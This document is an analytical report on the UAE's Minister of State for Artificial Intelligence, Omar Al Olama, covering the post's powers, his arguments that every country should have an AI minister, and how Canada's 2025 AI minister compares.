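# Omar Sultan Al Olama's post as a model for AI ministers in other countries

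## The UAE's AI minister: how the post was created and what it controls

Omar Sultan Al Olama sits in the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, Digital Economy and Remote Work Applications. When he took office in October 2017, he became the first member of any government with artificial intelligence in his title. Canada, Lebanon, Kazakhstan and the United Kingdom have since created AI ministers, and reports on the new posts often mention that the UAE had one first.

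Whether those governments took anything from the Emirati example depends partly on what the post involved, and that has changed a good deal in nine years. At first it consisted of a title and a strategy. Al Olama later took on other subjects and offices, and since June 2026 he has also chaired a federal authority. But much of the UAE's reputation in AI rests on investment funds, language models and data centres that have never been part of his post.

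### The appointment of October 2017

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, ruler of Dubai and the UAE's vice president and prime minister, announced the post on 19 October 2017 in tweets about a cabinet reshuffle. In a translation published the same day by Zawya (2017), a business news site, he called AI "the next global wave" and said he wanted the country to be better prepared for it. GovInsider's *UAE appoints Minister for Artificial Intelligence* states the aim more ambitiously, as making the UAE the "world's most prepared country" for AI. In the reported tweets, Sheikh Mohammed gave no reason for the post other than preparedness and did not mention the new minister's powers, staff or budget.

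The national AI strategy, which Sheikh Mohammed had launched earlier the same week, describes the task more fully. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *His Highness Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid launches UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports that he described AI as the next stage after the government's electronic services, begun 16 years earlier, and its 2013 "Smart Government" programme. AI would speed up services at every level of government and spread through transport, health, space, water, education and other sectors. The ministry estimated that less paperwork and simpler transactions could bring savings of 50%, but did not explain how it reached that figure. It also promised a legal framework for people and machines working together. The ministry called the strategy the first of its kind in the world, which is true only if this refers to its focus on government performance,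 because Canada had announced a national AI strategy, mainly for research, in March 2017, and China had published its own plan in July.

Al Olama was 27 and came from the Prime Minister's Office, where he was deputy director of future development. He was also managing director of the World Government Summit, an annual conference in Dubai. Sheikh Mohammed credited him with leading the work on the AI strategy, which he would now carry out as minister.

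AI was one of several unusual subjects to get a minister that day. Sara Al Amiri, who was 30 and led the science team for the country's Mars mission, became minister for advanced sciences. Maryam Al Mehairi became minister of state for food security. The prime minister was using cabinet titles to mark subjects he expected to matter later, often before a large organisation existed for them, and he gave several of the titles to young officials. The AI post looks less unusual among these appointments than it does in a list of the world's AI ministers.

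### A minister without a ministry

In the UAE, a minister of state is a cabinet member who is responsible for a policy area without necessarily heading a full ministry. In Britain, the same title refers to a middle-ranking minister who works under a cabinet minister and usually has no seat in the cabinet.

The UAE Ministry of Justice's *Federal Law No. 1* (1972) gives each federal ministry its powers, and the government amends the text when a ministry's duties change. A minister of state's office can have a much less formal legal basis. The UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution No. (73) of 2020* (2020) repealed a 2013 resolution by which the cabinet had set up one such office. This is only one case, but it suggests that a prime minister with the cabinet's support can open or close such an office quickly and without a new statute.

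Ministers of state have varied duties. According to the official list of the UAE Cabinet, Khalifa Al Marar handles relations with Arab countries, Iran and Türkiye from inside the foreign ministry, while Maryam Al Hammadi, also a minister of state, runs the cabinet's secretariat. A minister of state's subject can also become a ministry. Thani Al Zeyoudi was minister of state for foreign trade until June 2025, when Sheikh Mohammed created a Ministry of Foreign Trade and put him in charge of it, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*. AI has never had its own ministry, though its minister has gained other subjects and other jobs.

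Al Olama's portfolio first grew in July 2020, during a restructuring of most of the federal government. Sheikh Mohammed planned to merge about half of the federal authorities with other bodies and to replace half of the government's service centres with digital platforms within two years, according to Dubai Media Office's *The UAE government ministers sworn in*. Al Olama also became responsible for the digital economy and "remote work applications". He now had an economic target as well as an administrative one, because the government wanted the digital economy to make up a larger share of national output.

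In February 2023 Al Olama became director-general of the Prime Minister's Office while keeping his existing duties, as Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces cabinet reshuffle* reported. This probably added more to his influence than the longer title had. The Prime Minister's Office is part of the centre of government, the offices around a head of government that steer the departments, so its director-general has a reason to deal with all of them. But Sheikh Mohammed gave the job to Al Olama as an individual, not as part of the AI post, so a successor could hold either one without the other.

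Al Olama also holds many other positions that a country would not reproduce by creating a minister with the same title. According to his official biography, the UAE Cabinet's *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama*, he chairs the UAE's Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain Council and the Dubai Chamber of Digital Economy. He is also vice chairman of the federal committee on the government's digital transformation and of a Dubai committee on future technology, and deputy managing director of the Dubai Future Foundation. The Dubai bodies are outside the federal government.

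The UAE Government (2025) described the minister's responsibilities on its public portal in October 2025, eight months before the new authority. Al Olama was to raise government performance by investing in AI tools and applying them across sectors, increase the digital economy's contribution to output, and make the country a reference point for remote work. These are aims, and the description includes no power to license, inspect or fine anyone, or to overrule another minister. For its first eight and a half years, the post was essentially a coordinating role with a small policy office. It aligned the work of many departments but did not run a sector itself.

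### The Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data

On 14 June 2026 Sheikh Mohammed announced a federal body for AI, public data and digital government. Its Arabic name, in the state news agency's report as carried by Emarat Al Youm's *محمد بن راشد* (2026), translates as the Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data. The official English text, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*, has the shorter "Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority". The Authority reports directly to the cabinet, and Al Olama is its chairman. It takes over the functions of three bodies:

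- the Office of Artificial Intelligence, Digital Economy and Remote Work Applications, which was Al Olama's own office;
- the digital government arm of the Telecommunications and Digital Government Regulatory Authority (TDRA), the federal telecoms regulator;
- the UAE Data Office, also called the Emirates Data Office.

The government founded the Data Office in 2021. UAE Legislation's *Federal Decree by Law of 2021 Establishing of the Emirates Data Office* (2021) gave it legal personality, financial and administrative independence, and the task of developing policy and legislation on data protection. But the office never became fully operational, according to *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026) by the American law firm Morgan Lewis. Al Olama already had the first of the three bodies and the third barely functioned, so his main practical gain was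 the TDRA's digital government staff. Until then, he had influenced digital government mainly as vice chairman of a committee.

The post's duties have changed more than its administrative structure. According to Dubai Media Office, the Authority's functions include the national AI strategy, managing government data and its sharing between federal bodies, operating national data platforms, and designing digital services for the public. Under the announced terms, the Authority also sets standards for data and AI management and ensures that federal entities comply with them. This power is new for the post. Before June 2026, Al Olama could only encourage ministries to adopt AI or share their data.

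Those terms do not make him a regulator of the AI industry. The compliance function covers federal entities, and the announcement includes no comparable power over private companies. In the official text, the Authority's role is "proposing" laws, which is weaker than "developing" them, the verb used in the Gulf News article *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda* (Ata, 2026). There is also no federal AI law for the Authority to enforce. *UAE establishes new federal authority for AI and data*, by Al Tamimi & Company, explains that the rules that apply to AI in the UAE are spread across the cybercrime law, the penal code, the civil code and the data protection regimes.

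That is most likely to change with personal data. The UAE has had a federal data protection law since 2021, but the government has never issued the regulations needed to make it workable, and no regulator has had a clear duty to enforce it against companies. Morgan Lewis reports that the market generally expects the Authority to take this on. It also notes that nobody has yet said whether the Authority or the TDRA, which remains the telecoms regulator, will oversee connected devices that gather data. The financial free zones in Dubai and Abu Dhabi already have their own data protection commissioners, who issue decisions and impose sanctions.

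Much therefore depends on the decree founding the Authority, and none has come to light. The official text of 14 June reports that Sheikh Mohammed approved the Authority but does not mention a law, decree or cabinet resolution. Al Tamimi & Company, a Gulf law firm, writes that the practical importance of the whole reform depends on the formal mandate, particularly on whether it includes powers to make rules, supervise and enforce. A decree would not guarantee an active Authority, since the Data Office had one and hardly operated. Without one, though, the list of functions in the announcement is a statement of what the government intends the Authority to do.

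Al Olama still held his title in October 2026, when he appeared under it in Sky News Arabia's *الإمارات تكشف لأول مرة عن "برج مراقبة الوكلاء" لمتابعة قرارات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). The report is about a "control tower" for following the decisions of the government's AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human direction.

### What lies outside the post

Even within the federal government, Al Olama is not the most senior person in charge of AI. In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed renamed the Ministerial Development Council, a committee of ministers that reviews policy and legislation, as the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a vice president and deputy prime minister and the President's brother, chairs it, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*. The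 renaming was part of a plan to move 50% of government work to AI systems within two years, as Sharjah24's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames council to boost AI-led government* (2026) reported. The plan resembles the task Al Olama was given in 2017, but Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, chairs the taskforce for it and Sheikh Mansour oversees it, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government*.

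Most of the UAE's AI money, research laboratories and companies are in Abu Dhabi, the largest and richest emirate, whose ruler, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also President of the UAE. On 22 January 2024 he created Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council by law to attract investment, partnerships and talent to the emirate, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adoption of law establishing the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council*. He made his brother Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, its chairman. Sheikh Tahnoon has also chaired G42, the country's best-known AI company, and MGX, an AI investment company that began in 2024 with G42 and the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala as founding partners. G42 is the Emirati company building Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and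 other American companies agreed to take part in in May 2025.

Publicly funded research falls under yet another authority. Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council, created in 2020, oversees the Technology Innovation Institute, which built the Falcon family of open language models. The council's secretary general, Faisal Al Bannai, became an adviser to the President in April 2024 with the rank of minister. The UAE thus has a second official of ministerial rank whose work includes AI, though AI is not in his title.

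Al Olama's official biography places him on the advisory board of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. It lists no position at G42, MGX, Mubadala or either of the two Abu Dhabi councils. The new Authority's duty to align federal and local digital projects may give him some say in how Abu Dhabi's administration uses AI, but it does not cover the emirate's investments or companies. A foreign government that appointed an AI minister in the hope of reproducing the UAE's position in AI would be copying an office that had little to do with the capital and computing power behind that position.

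This division of power lends some support to the suspicion that the post was mainly publicity. Sheikh Mohammed announced it on Twitter, giving a reason for it but no powers, and the first sentence of Al Olama's official biography mentions that he was the world's first minister in the field. The same government likes to be first, and in June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed announced that an AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. For 2017 itself the suspicion is hard to dispel, because the official record of the minister's early work consists largely of strategies and positions held, with little about decisions that would have gone differently without him. It has become much less plausible since, because the post has acquired an office, a wider portfolio in 2020 and, after almost nine years under the same minister, an authority with a duty to check federal bodies.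 A small country competing for foreign engineers and investors also had good reason to want both publicity and substance.

### Precedent and model

Because other countries appointed AI ministers after the UAE did, the UAE's post is almost automatically a precedent, meaning an earlier case that others can point to whether or not they copied it. It is a model only if a later government knowingly adopted all or part of its design, which is harder to show.

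The weakest evidence is a journalist or analyst mentioning the UAE when another country appoints an AI minister. This shows that the Emirati post is well known, but not what the appointing government had in mind. The evidence is stronger if that government itself cited the UAE in a speech, decree or briefing when it created the post. Its leaders then knew of the example and thought it worth citing, although they may have done so only to make a new title seem less unusual.

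Another government's post counts as a copy of the UAE's design only if it shares features particular to the UAE and there is some sign that the likeness was deliberate. Cabinet members without a full ministry are common, so that feature alone is weak evidence. Stronger evidence would be a minister who came from the head of government's own office, whose first task was to get the state to use AI, and who left investment and research to others. A government that created its post before June 2026 can have copied only the coordinating role, because the Authority did not yet exist.

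## Al Olama on whether other governments should have AI ministers

Al Olama has argued publicly since at least 2023 that every country should have an AI minister. He usually argues from history, saying that energy, aviation and telecommunications each got a minister once they touched everyone's life, and that AI has now reached the same point. The historical evidence is weaker than he suggests. His description of his own job contains a better argument, but it supports having someone coordinate a government's use of AI, which a minister with a different title could do.

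### His statements from 2017 to 2026

At first Al Olama spoke mostly about what the post would do for the UAE. A few hours after taking his oath in October 2017, he joined a panel in Abu Dhabi for an energy prize. He talked there about using AI against climate change and said that the dangers some scientists predicted were "still a long time away", Langton reported in *Artificial intelligence can help humanity, UAE's new minister says*. At 27, he told Cynthia Johnson in *How the UAE's New Minister of AI Views the Future Of Tech* that creating the post was a "pioneering step" which many countries and international organisations applauded. He did not name a government that planned to do the same.

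Early in his term, Al Olama heard the idea of AI ministers in other countries discussed at a closed roundtable of more than 50 AI experts. He had organised it with the Future Society, a policy group then at Harvard's Kennedy School. According to Futurism, whose reporter attended, one participant said that governments wanting to speed up AI adoption needed "a minister of AI like Dubai does". Others asked where that would stop, and whether there should be a minister of DNA too. Futurism did not name the speakers or report a reply from Al Olama.

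In a 2020 interview carried by Retail Banker International, Al Olama said that having an AI minister "proves to the world" that the UAE's leaders believe in AI. He added that most countries were reluctant to invest in new technologies. This is a reason to be first, or at least early, because appointing an AI minister would prove much less after dozens of other countries had done so.

In a 2023 interview, *Omar Al Olama*, TIME asked Al Olama how important it was for governments to have ministers specifically for AI. He replied that there had been no energy ministry when people depended on coal and wood fires, but that once producing and distributing energy became vital, "every single government in the world appointed a Minister for energy". He said the same had happened with telecommunications, and he put AI "at the same level".

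That December, Alan Murray of Fortune asked why AI needed a minister when social media and genetics had not. Al Olama added aviation to his examples and drew a general rule from them. *UAE's AI industry is benefiting from visa restrictions elsewhere* (Gordon and Murray, 2023) quotes him as saying that governments create a ministerial position for any technology that "touches every facet of life and has a huge impact on government".

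Al Olama's January 2024 TIME essay, *I Was the First AI Minister in History*, begins with a 2017 meeting at which a senior official mocked the UAE for appointing someone the age of his son to regulate "a hypothetical technology". The official took the appointment as proof that the Emirati government had too much time and money. Al Olama answered that AI was no longer hypothetical and deserved far more time and resources from governments everywhere. That is a fair reply, but a government can spend more time on AI without appointing a minister for it.

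Three months later, at an Atlantic Council event, he predicted that many more countries would appoint AI ministers in the coming years. He expected AI to become a foundation of most governments and said "we need to have more focused government positions" to study its effects and steer it. This is less specific than what he had told TIME, because a senior official or the head of an agency could also hold a focused position.

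Al Olama made his most sweeping and most recent statement on the subject on a panel in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. The moderator, Samir Saran, jokingly asked him whether he had bragging rights as the first AI minister. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Conversation* (2026), Al Olama replied that he had expected "every country will have a minister of AI" by 2026 and was sad that this had not happened. Saran moved on without asking why every country needed one. The remark was an aside and probably half-serious, but it fits what Al Olama had been saying since 2023.

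None of these remarks is about a particular country's new post, and no public comment by Al Olama on the Canadian, British or other new AI ministers has come to light, though he has had opportunities to make one. In October 2025 he met Evan Solomon, who had become Canada's first AI minister that year. The Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes successful visit to the Gulf to strengthen trade ties* (2025) calls Al Olama Solomon's "counterpart" but includes no comment from Al Olama. Earlier that month, Al Olama spoke in Astana and praised Kazakhstan's "pioneering role" in AI, according to Aletihad's *UAE stands as global model in AI leadership* (2025). The article also welcomes Kazakhstan's new AI ministry, but in the news agency's words, not his.

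In July 2026, Al Olama represented the UAE's president at a United Nations dialogue on AI governance in Geneva. According to the state news agency's report, published in Al Bayan as *نيابةً عن رئيس الدولة* (2026), he called the UAE an advanced national model and asked governments, key sectors and societies to combine their efforts. The report does not mention AI ministers.

### The job he describes

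Al Olama gave his fullest account of what an AI minister does in the December 2023 interview with Murray, transcribed in Fortune's *Insight from the UAE's minister for A.I. on the tensions* (2023). He says that the minister oversees the use of AI across government departments and passes on what one department has learned to the next, so that the government is "not constantly learning from zero".

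The most important part, in his view, is watching for spillovers. A department that adopts AI in its own field may help or harm people in other fields or many years later, and somebody with a broad view has to anticipate these effects. He gave no example, but one might be a transport ministry that saves money by automating its buses and leaves the labour ministry to deal with the drivers who lose their jobs.

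This puts oversight in one place and leaves the use of AI to the departments, which then need people who understand it. Al Olama told Murray that more than 400 officials, all at director level or above, had taken an eight-month course with Kellogg College at the University of Oxford. He said they had become the government's own AI experts and were increasingly advising its ministers.

In April 2025, Al Olama said at an event in Dubai that the government would assess and rate every department on how effectively it used AI (Alomar, 2025, *UAE to evaluate government departments on AI use, minister says*). Ratings give some leverage to a minister who cannot give other ministers orders, as Al Olama could not at the time.

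The course and the ratings give a more concrete idea of the job than its title does. Neither is evidence that departments used AI better because a minister was watching them. A count of trained officials measures effort, and a department can score well by adopting AI systems it did not need.

The kind of AI minister Al Olama describes needs access to every department and enough standing for other departments to take notice. He has had both since 2023, when he also began running the Prime Minister's Office. But the role he describes doesn't require a minister who works only on AI or has AI in the title. A digital minister or a minister in the cabinet office could do the same work if the head of government wanted it done.

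### Energy, aviation and telecommunications

Al Olama argues that energy, aviation and telecommunications got their own ministers when they became important enough, and that AI resembles them. The first claim is only partly true.

Britain fits Al Olama's account best, at least for a time. It created a Ministry of Fuel and Power in 1942, a Ministry of Civil Aviation in 1945 and a Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications in 1969. But the aviation ministry merged with the transport ministry in 1953, and the telecommunications ministry lasted only five years. Responsibility for energy has since moved in and out of larger departments.

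The dates also don't fit his explanation well. Britain set up its fuel ministry largely because of a wartime coal shortage, while it still depended on coal. The United States created its Department of Energy in 1977, after an oil crisis and long after electricity had reached almost every home. In both countries, a shortage seems to have mattered more than how widely people used the technology.

The UAE is an awkward case for him because none of his three examples, energy, aviation and telecommunications, has a ministry to itself there. When Al Olama took his oath, Suhail Al Mazrouei was Minister of Energy and Industry, according to photo captions in Langton's article. Sheikh Mohammed combined energy with infrastructure in July 2020. Aviation and telecommunications each have a federal authority but no ministry.

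Paula Bogantes Zamora, who sat beside Al Olama on the New Delhi panel, was Costa Rica's minister of science, innovation, technology and telecommunications. Costa Rica's environment ministry handles energy, and its ministry of public works and transport handles aviation.

A handful of countries are too few to show how common separate ministries are, but they do show that "every single government" is an exaggeration if it means a minister with no other subject. They support a weaker claim, that governments usually make some minister responsible for a technology once the economy depends on it, often alongside related subjects. For AI, this precedent supports having a digital or technology minister at least as much as a separate AI minister.

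A deeper problem with the second claim is that Al Olama's job differs from an energy minister's. An energy ministry runs a sector. It plans power supply, negotiates over fuel and deals with the companies that own power stations and grids, but it does not oversee how other departments use electricity. Al Olama's job, as he describes it, is almost entirely to coordinate what other departments do with AI. The AI equivalent of an energy minister would be responsible for data centres, chips and models, and in the UAE Abu Dhabi's councils and companies control most of those.

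A finance ministry would have been a closer comparison, because it checks all departments' spending without running their services. A minister for digital government would also have been closer. Neither would have helped Al Olama's case much, since finance ministries have existed for centuries and a digital minister is the obvious alternative to an AI minister.

### His qualifications

Al Olama does not want all governments to treat AI the same way. In the 2023 interview with TIME, he called it "very healthy" that the European Union, China and the United States had chosen different approaches. He said nobody would get it right the first time and countries could borrow what worked from each other. He made a similar point at Dubai's World Governments Summit in February 2026. "We don't preach," he told Gregory (2026), in *UAE harnesses AI to slash bureaucracy and speed up public services*, and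 he described the summit as a place where governments could see good solutions from everywhere.

Al Olama was talking about regulation in the TIME interview, but his reasoning applies equally to how a government divides up its work. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with his disappointment, two weeks after the summit, that some countries still had no AI minister, because governments can learn by comparing arrangements only if some of them try a different one.

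He also insists that no country can govern AI alone. He told TIME that he had once thought the UAE could manage by itself but was now "100% certain" that it could not. Speaking to Fortune, he compared AI with climate change, where harm crosses borders, delay makes the problem worse and there are few experts. In a 2024 essay in TIME, he asked his counterparts around the world to agree on a set of basic laws for AI.

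This could be another argument for AI ministers, since each would know whom to call abroad, but Solomon's trip to the Gulf suggests that titles matter less than the argument implies. In Abu Dhabi he met Al Olama but signed an agreement on AI with the UAE's investment minister. In Qatar he discussed AI with the minister of communications and information technology, and the two issued a joint statement, according to the Government of Canada.

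Al Olama's last qualification is that a government has to provide the necessities first and "then look at things like AI", as he told the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath in November 2025, quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *In an AI-Driven World, Al Olama Makes the Case for Cognitive Breadth*. He said that doing his military service while a minister had taught him that people care about their next meal and not about how AI will transform industries.

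Taken strictly, this would mean that some poor countries should not have an AI minister yet, though three months later Al Olama was sorry that any country lacked one. He may see no conflict, since a minister of state with a small office costs little, and much less than the data centres and research institutes that people associate with the UAE.

### The case for leaving AI with other ministers

Mark Robbins, a Canadian researcher and public servant, argued against a separate AI department in *Why creating an AI department is not a good idea* (Policy Options, 2020). He used almost the same comparison as Al Olama but reached the opposite conclusion. He wrote that AI, like electricity, turns up in many fields that otherwise have little in common, and that a "department of electricity" regulating every use of electric power would be unwieldy and have no clear purpose. The rules for a traffic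 camera that uses AI have more to do with traffic cameras than with a program that plays chess.

The energy ministry in Al Olama's comparison oversees the supply of power, while Robbins's imaginary department oversees its uses. Robbins's version better describes Al Olama's own work, which is on the uses of AI.

Robbins also feared that a central department would take the other departments' AI staff. He pointed to Shared Services Canada, which the Canadian government set up in 2011 to combine its computing services, and said critics blamed it for making those services worse. He preferred to let departments run their own AI systems, while the central agencies and the innovation ministry set overall policy and a minister for digital government provided political leadership.

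Much of this does not apply to the Emirati post. Robbins was arguing against a large department, and he noted that the UAE had a minister for AI but no department. Training 400 officials to work inside their own departments is close to what he wanted. Al Olama shares his starting point, and told TIME that "AI is not one technology" and that self-driving cars and language models need different answers. But in the same interview he also spoke of creating a "ministry" for AI, though elsewhere he has spoken of ministers and positions. The objections to a ministry are much stronger than those to a minister with a small office.

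Later critics have objected to separating AI from digital policy, which is a problem for a small office too. Heloise Dunlop made this argument in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, in July 2026, when Britain broke up its technology department and moved AI to the centre of government. She called AI an "expansive and ill-defined policy area" that the old department could consider together with other new technologies and the government's digital strategy. She also doubted that the move would get the public sector to use more AI, because Britain's digital service had struggled to change how departments worked while based in the Cabinet Office. If she is right, the weakness in Al Olama's design is the coordinating role itself, whatever the minister's title.

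In *AI strategy is only as strong as its digital and data foundations* (2026), Donna Phillips, who chairs the Royal Statistical Society's AI task force, gives a practical reason for keeping AI and data together. Phillips uses the example of anonymous health records, in which AI systems can find patterns that reveal who the patients are. Whether the records are really anonymous therefore depends partly on which systems someone runs on them. An AI minister and a data minister in different departments would each control only part of what determines whether the records are anonymous.

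Another objection concerns regulation. The Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told a parliamentary committee that it would be healthier not to put AI governance under a single ministry, according to openparliament.ca. He said Canada's innovation ministry exists to help the economy grow, but the government also had to deal with harms and national security. The same concern could apply to an AI minister whose main task is to spread AI, as Al Olama's has been.

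Leaving AI to the existing sectors also has critics. An article from Brookings, an American think tank, argues for a new digital agency because the laws behind existing regulators date from the industrial economy. It also argues that handling AI sector by sector does not amount to a national policy. *Government in the Age of Superintelligence* (2025), from the British think tank Policy Exchange, combined dedicated AI ministers with existing departments. It proposed a minister of state for AI in every department, who would meet in a joint council, as City AM reported in *Government urged to add AI minister to every department*. That would put political responsibility close to where AI is used, but it would also create a great many ministers.

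Al Olama does not seem to have replied publicly to any of these critics. His point about spillovers is a good argument against leaving AI entirely to sector ministers, since a health minister has little reason to worry about how a hospital's AI system affects the labour market. But it does not address Dunlop's or Phillips's position, because a digital minister can look across departments as well as he can. His own post has moved closer to their position, since he is now responsible for AI together with government data and digital services.

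## Canada's Minister of Artificial Intelligence, 2025

Prime Minister Mark Carney announced his cabinet on 13 May 2025, two weeks after winning a general election, and named Evan Solomon Canada's first Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation. Solomon, a former television host, had just entered Parliament. Journalists soon compared the post with the UAE's, but Carney and Solomon explained it in terms of Canada's economy, and its legal form came from an earlier Canadian reform.

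### Carney's reasons

Before Solomon's appointment, AI belonged mostly to the industry portfolio, according to The Canadian Press' *Former journalist Evan Solomon named first-ever federal AI minister* (2025). Carney split that job in two. Times Higher Education's *Carney told to prioritise science after splitting Cabinet role* (2025) reports that Mélanie Joly became minister of industry and Solomon took AI and digital innovation, while science no longer appeared in either title.

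During the campaign, Carney called AI a key pillar of his plan to transform the economy, according to Queen's University's *Prime Minister Carney appoints first Minister of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). His party promised to build data centres quickly, give smaller businesses a tax credit for adopting AI, and expand the national AI institutes' programmes for turning research into products. Critics had complained for years that Canada was good at AI research but slow to make money from it. The party said little about regulation during the campaign, although the previous government's AI bill had not become law before the election.

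An energetic industry minister could have acted on these reasons to do more about AI. A year later, Solomon told Global News why the post was separate. Canada's first AI strategy, from 2017, had been "vertical" and mainly about recruiting researchers, he said, but AI had since gone "totally horizontal". He said Carney saw a geopolitical realignment and a technological revolution happening at once and wanted "someone specifically focused" on them. This is close to Al Olama's argument that a technology needs a minister once it touches every part of life. But Solomon did not mention Al Olama, and he was explaining his own job in hindsight.

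### A minister without a department

Solomon is a full cabinet minister. The Government of Canada's *Salaries Act* (1985) lists the ministers whom the state pays and gives them all the same salary. It does not name a minister for AI, but it allows for "three additional ministers", and Solomon appears to hold one of those places, which Parliament added in 2018 for reasons unrelated to AI. Carney could therefore create the post, and a later prime minister could drop it, without a new law.

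If Carney had copied Al Olama's title of minister of state, he would have created a more junior post. The Library of Parliament explains that the role of a Canadian minister of state without a ministry is to "assist" other ministers.

The Act gives the three additional ministers no departments, but the cabinet can assign existing ones to support them. On the day of Solomon's appointment, it assigned him Industry and Canadian Heritage through the *Order Designating the Department of Industry and the Department of Canadian Heritage* (Canada Gazette, 2025). Seven weeks later, the *Order Designating the Department of Industry to Provide Support to the Minister* (Canada Gazette, 2025) repealed the first order and left him with only Industry. Neither order gives a reason.

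Solomon works, in effect, from inside Joly's department. Under the Salaries Act, he may use its services and delegate his own powers to its officials. Joly, as the minister in charge, keeps certain financial powers, including some over payments, but may delegate them to him.

Many reports nevertheless said that Carney had created an AI "ministry", and Solomon has used the word himself. He has an office with its own staff, but he had no department in 2025 and seems to have none now. The second order was still in force in June 2026. In November the industry department, which calls itself Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, was still publishing his news releases, including *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada's international AI partnerships* (2026).

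### Comparisons with the UAE

Lin's GovInsider article *Canada appoints first AI minister* opened with the Emirati post and said Canada's came "just six years" later, though the gap was more than seven and a half years. Global Finance's *Canada* placed Canada on a list of countries with AI ministers that already included the UAE, France and Taiwan, although Taiwan's minister was for digital affairs and did not have AI in the title. Neither article suggests that Carney had the UAE in mind.

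Carney, Solomon and their officials do not cite the UAE as a reason for the post or a source of its design in their main statements about it. The two orders do not mention the UAE, and neither does Solomon's account of why Carney wanted an AI minister. *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), the June 2026 announcement of a new national AI strategy, named the UAE only as one of twelve partners that had signed agreements or joint statements with Canada. An official may have compared the post to the UAE's in a less prominent place. Canada's appointment fits Al Olama's 2024 prediction that many more countries would have AI ministers, but he could have been right without influencing anyone.

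Solomon visited the UAE in October 2025, when his post was five months old, so nothing he learned there can explain why Canada created it. The Government of Canada said he met Al Olama, his official counterpart, to find "partnership opportunities", the same purpose it gave for his meeting with the Emirati economy minister.

The main result of the trip was the memorandum with the investment minister, Mohamed Hassan Alsuwaidi, who also ran the Abu Dhabi state holding company ADQ. It set out a framework for both countries to invest in shared priorities, such as digital infrastructure and AI adoption, and to share technical expertise. Solomon also met the UAE's chief of government services and the head of the Abu Dhabi department that works to improve the emirate's administration. Both were well placed to discuss running a government with AI, but the official account omits what they discussed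 with him.

Canada and Germany have since formed a Sovereign Technology Alliance to share research, computing power and investment. Solomon's German partner in the alliance, Karsten Wildberger, is the minister for digital transformation and does not have AI in his title.

### Too many cooks

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, welcomed Solomon's appointment but asked on the first day how the cabinet would divide responsibility for AI. He expanded on this in a Globe and Mail article. In *Solomon's Choice*, he wrote that the new office looked in some ways like "an impossible job dressed up in ambition". The industry department had handled AI policy. Canadian Heritage had a say over copyright, and so over whether companies could train models on other people's work. Public Safety, Justice and the Treasury Board, which oversees the public service, also had claims to a role.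 Geist thought this was "too many cooks" and expected AI to become a "shared responsibility", with long delays while officials sought consensus and defended their territory.

Florian Martin-Bariteau, also at the University of Ottawa, told The Canadian Press that nobody knew who would bring AI into the public service, since Carney had also appointed a minister of government transformation and the Treasury Board had recently consulted on an AI strategy for federal staff. Adegboyega Ojo of Carleton University told Global Finance that Solomon might need a broader coordinating role than the government had planned.

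Solomon had promised the new strategy for the first quarter of 2026, but Carney launched it on 4 June. A few weeks before the launch, Julien Billot, who runs Scale AI, an organisation that helps businesses adopt AI, told Global News that "we are still waiting for the signal". The delay does not prove Geist's explanation, because there is no public evidence that rival departments held up the strategy. Solomon said he wanted to consult widely and get the strategy right, and the government had more than 11,000 submissions to read.

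The strategy set some large targets. It aimed for 250,000 new AI-related jobs in five years and for AI adoption to rise from just over 12% to 60% by 2034. Baxter (2026), in *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy*, found it "light on timelines and details". Carney was more specific about money in his speech that day, *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada's new national artificial intelligence strategy*. In Canadian dollars, he promised:

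- $700 million more to help smaller firms pay for computing power;
- $500 million for AI adoption and commercialisation in the regions;
- $500 million for a fund to buy stakes in promising AI companies;
- nearly $350 million for the national AI institutes;
- $200 million for AI in health care.

The latest federal budget set aside nearly $1 billion over several years for AI data centres, most of it from earlier allocations. Geist had warned that the initiative would fail if Solomon's time in office became known mainly for funding announcements. When Global News asked for a list of first-year accomplishments, Solomon's office pointed to international agreements and $417 million in investments.

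The government's bills show the division of responsibility more clearly than the strategy does. Justice Minister Sean Fraser introduced the bill that would criminalize distributing sexual deepfakes without consent. Marc Miller, who had taken over the heritage portfolio, tabled the Safe Social Media Act in June 2026, which covers companies that run AI chatbots, according to Unpublished's *Carney government hands new privacy provisions to yet-to-be-established digital regulator* (2026). Before that, Solomon had often referred questions about age limits for chatbots to Miller. "I just try not to answer for another minister," he told Global News.

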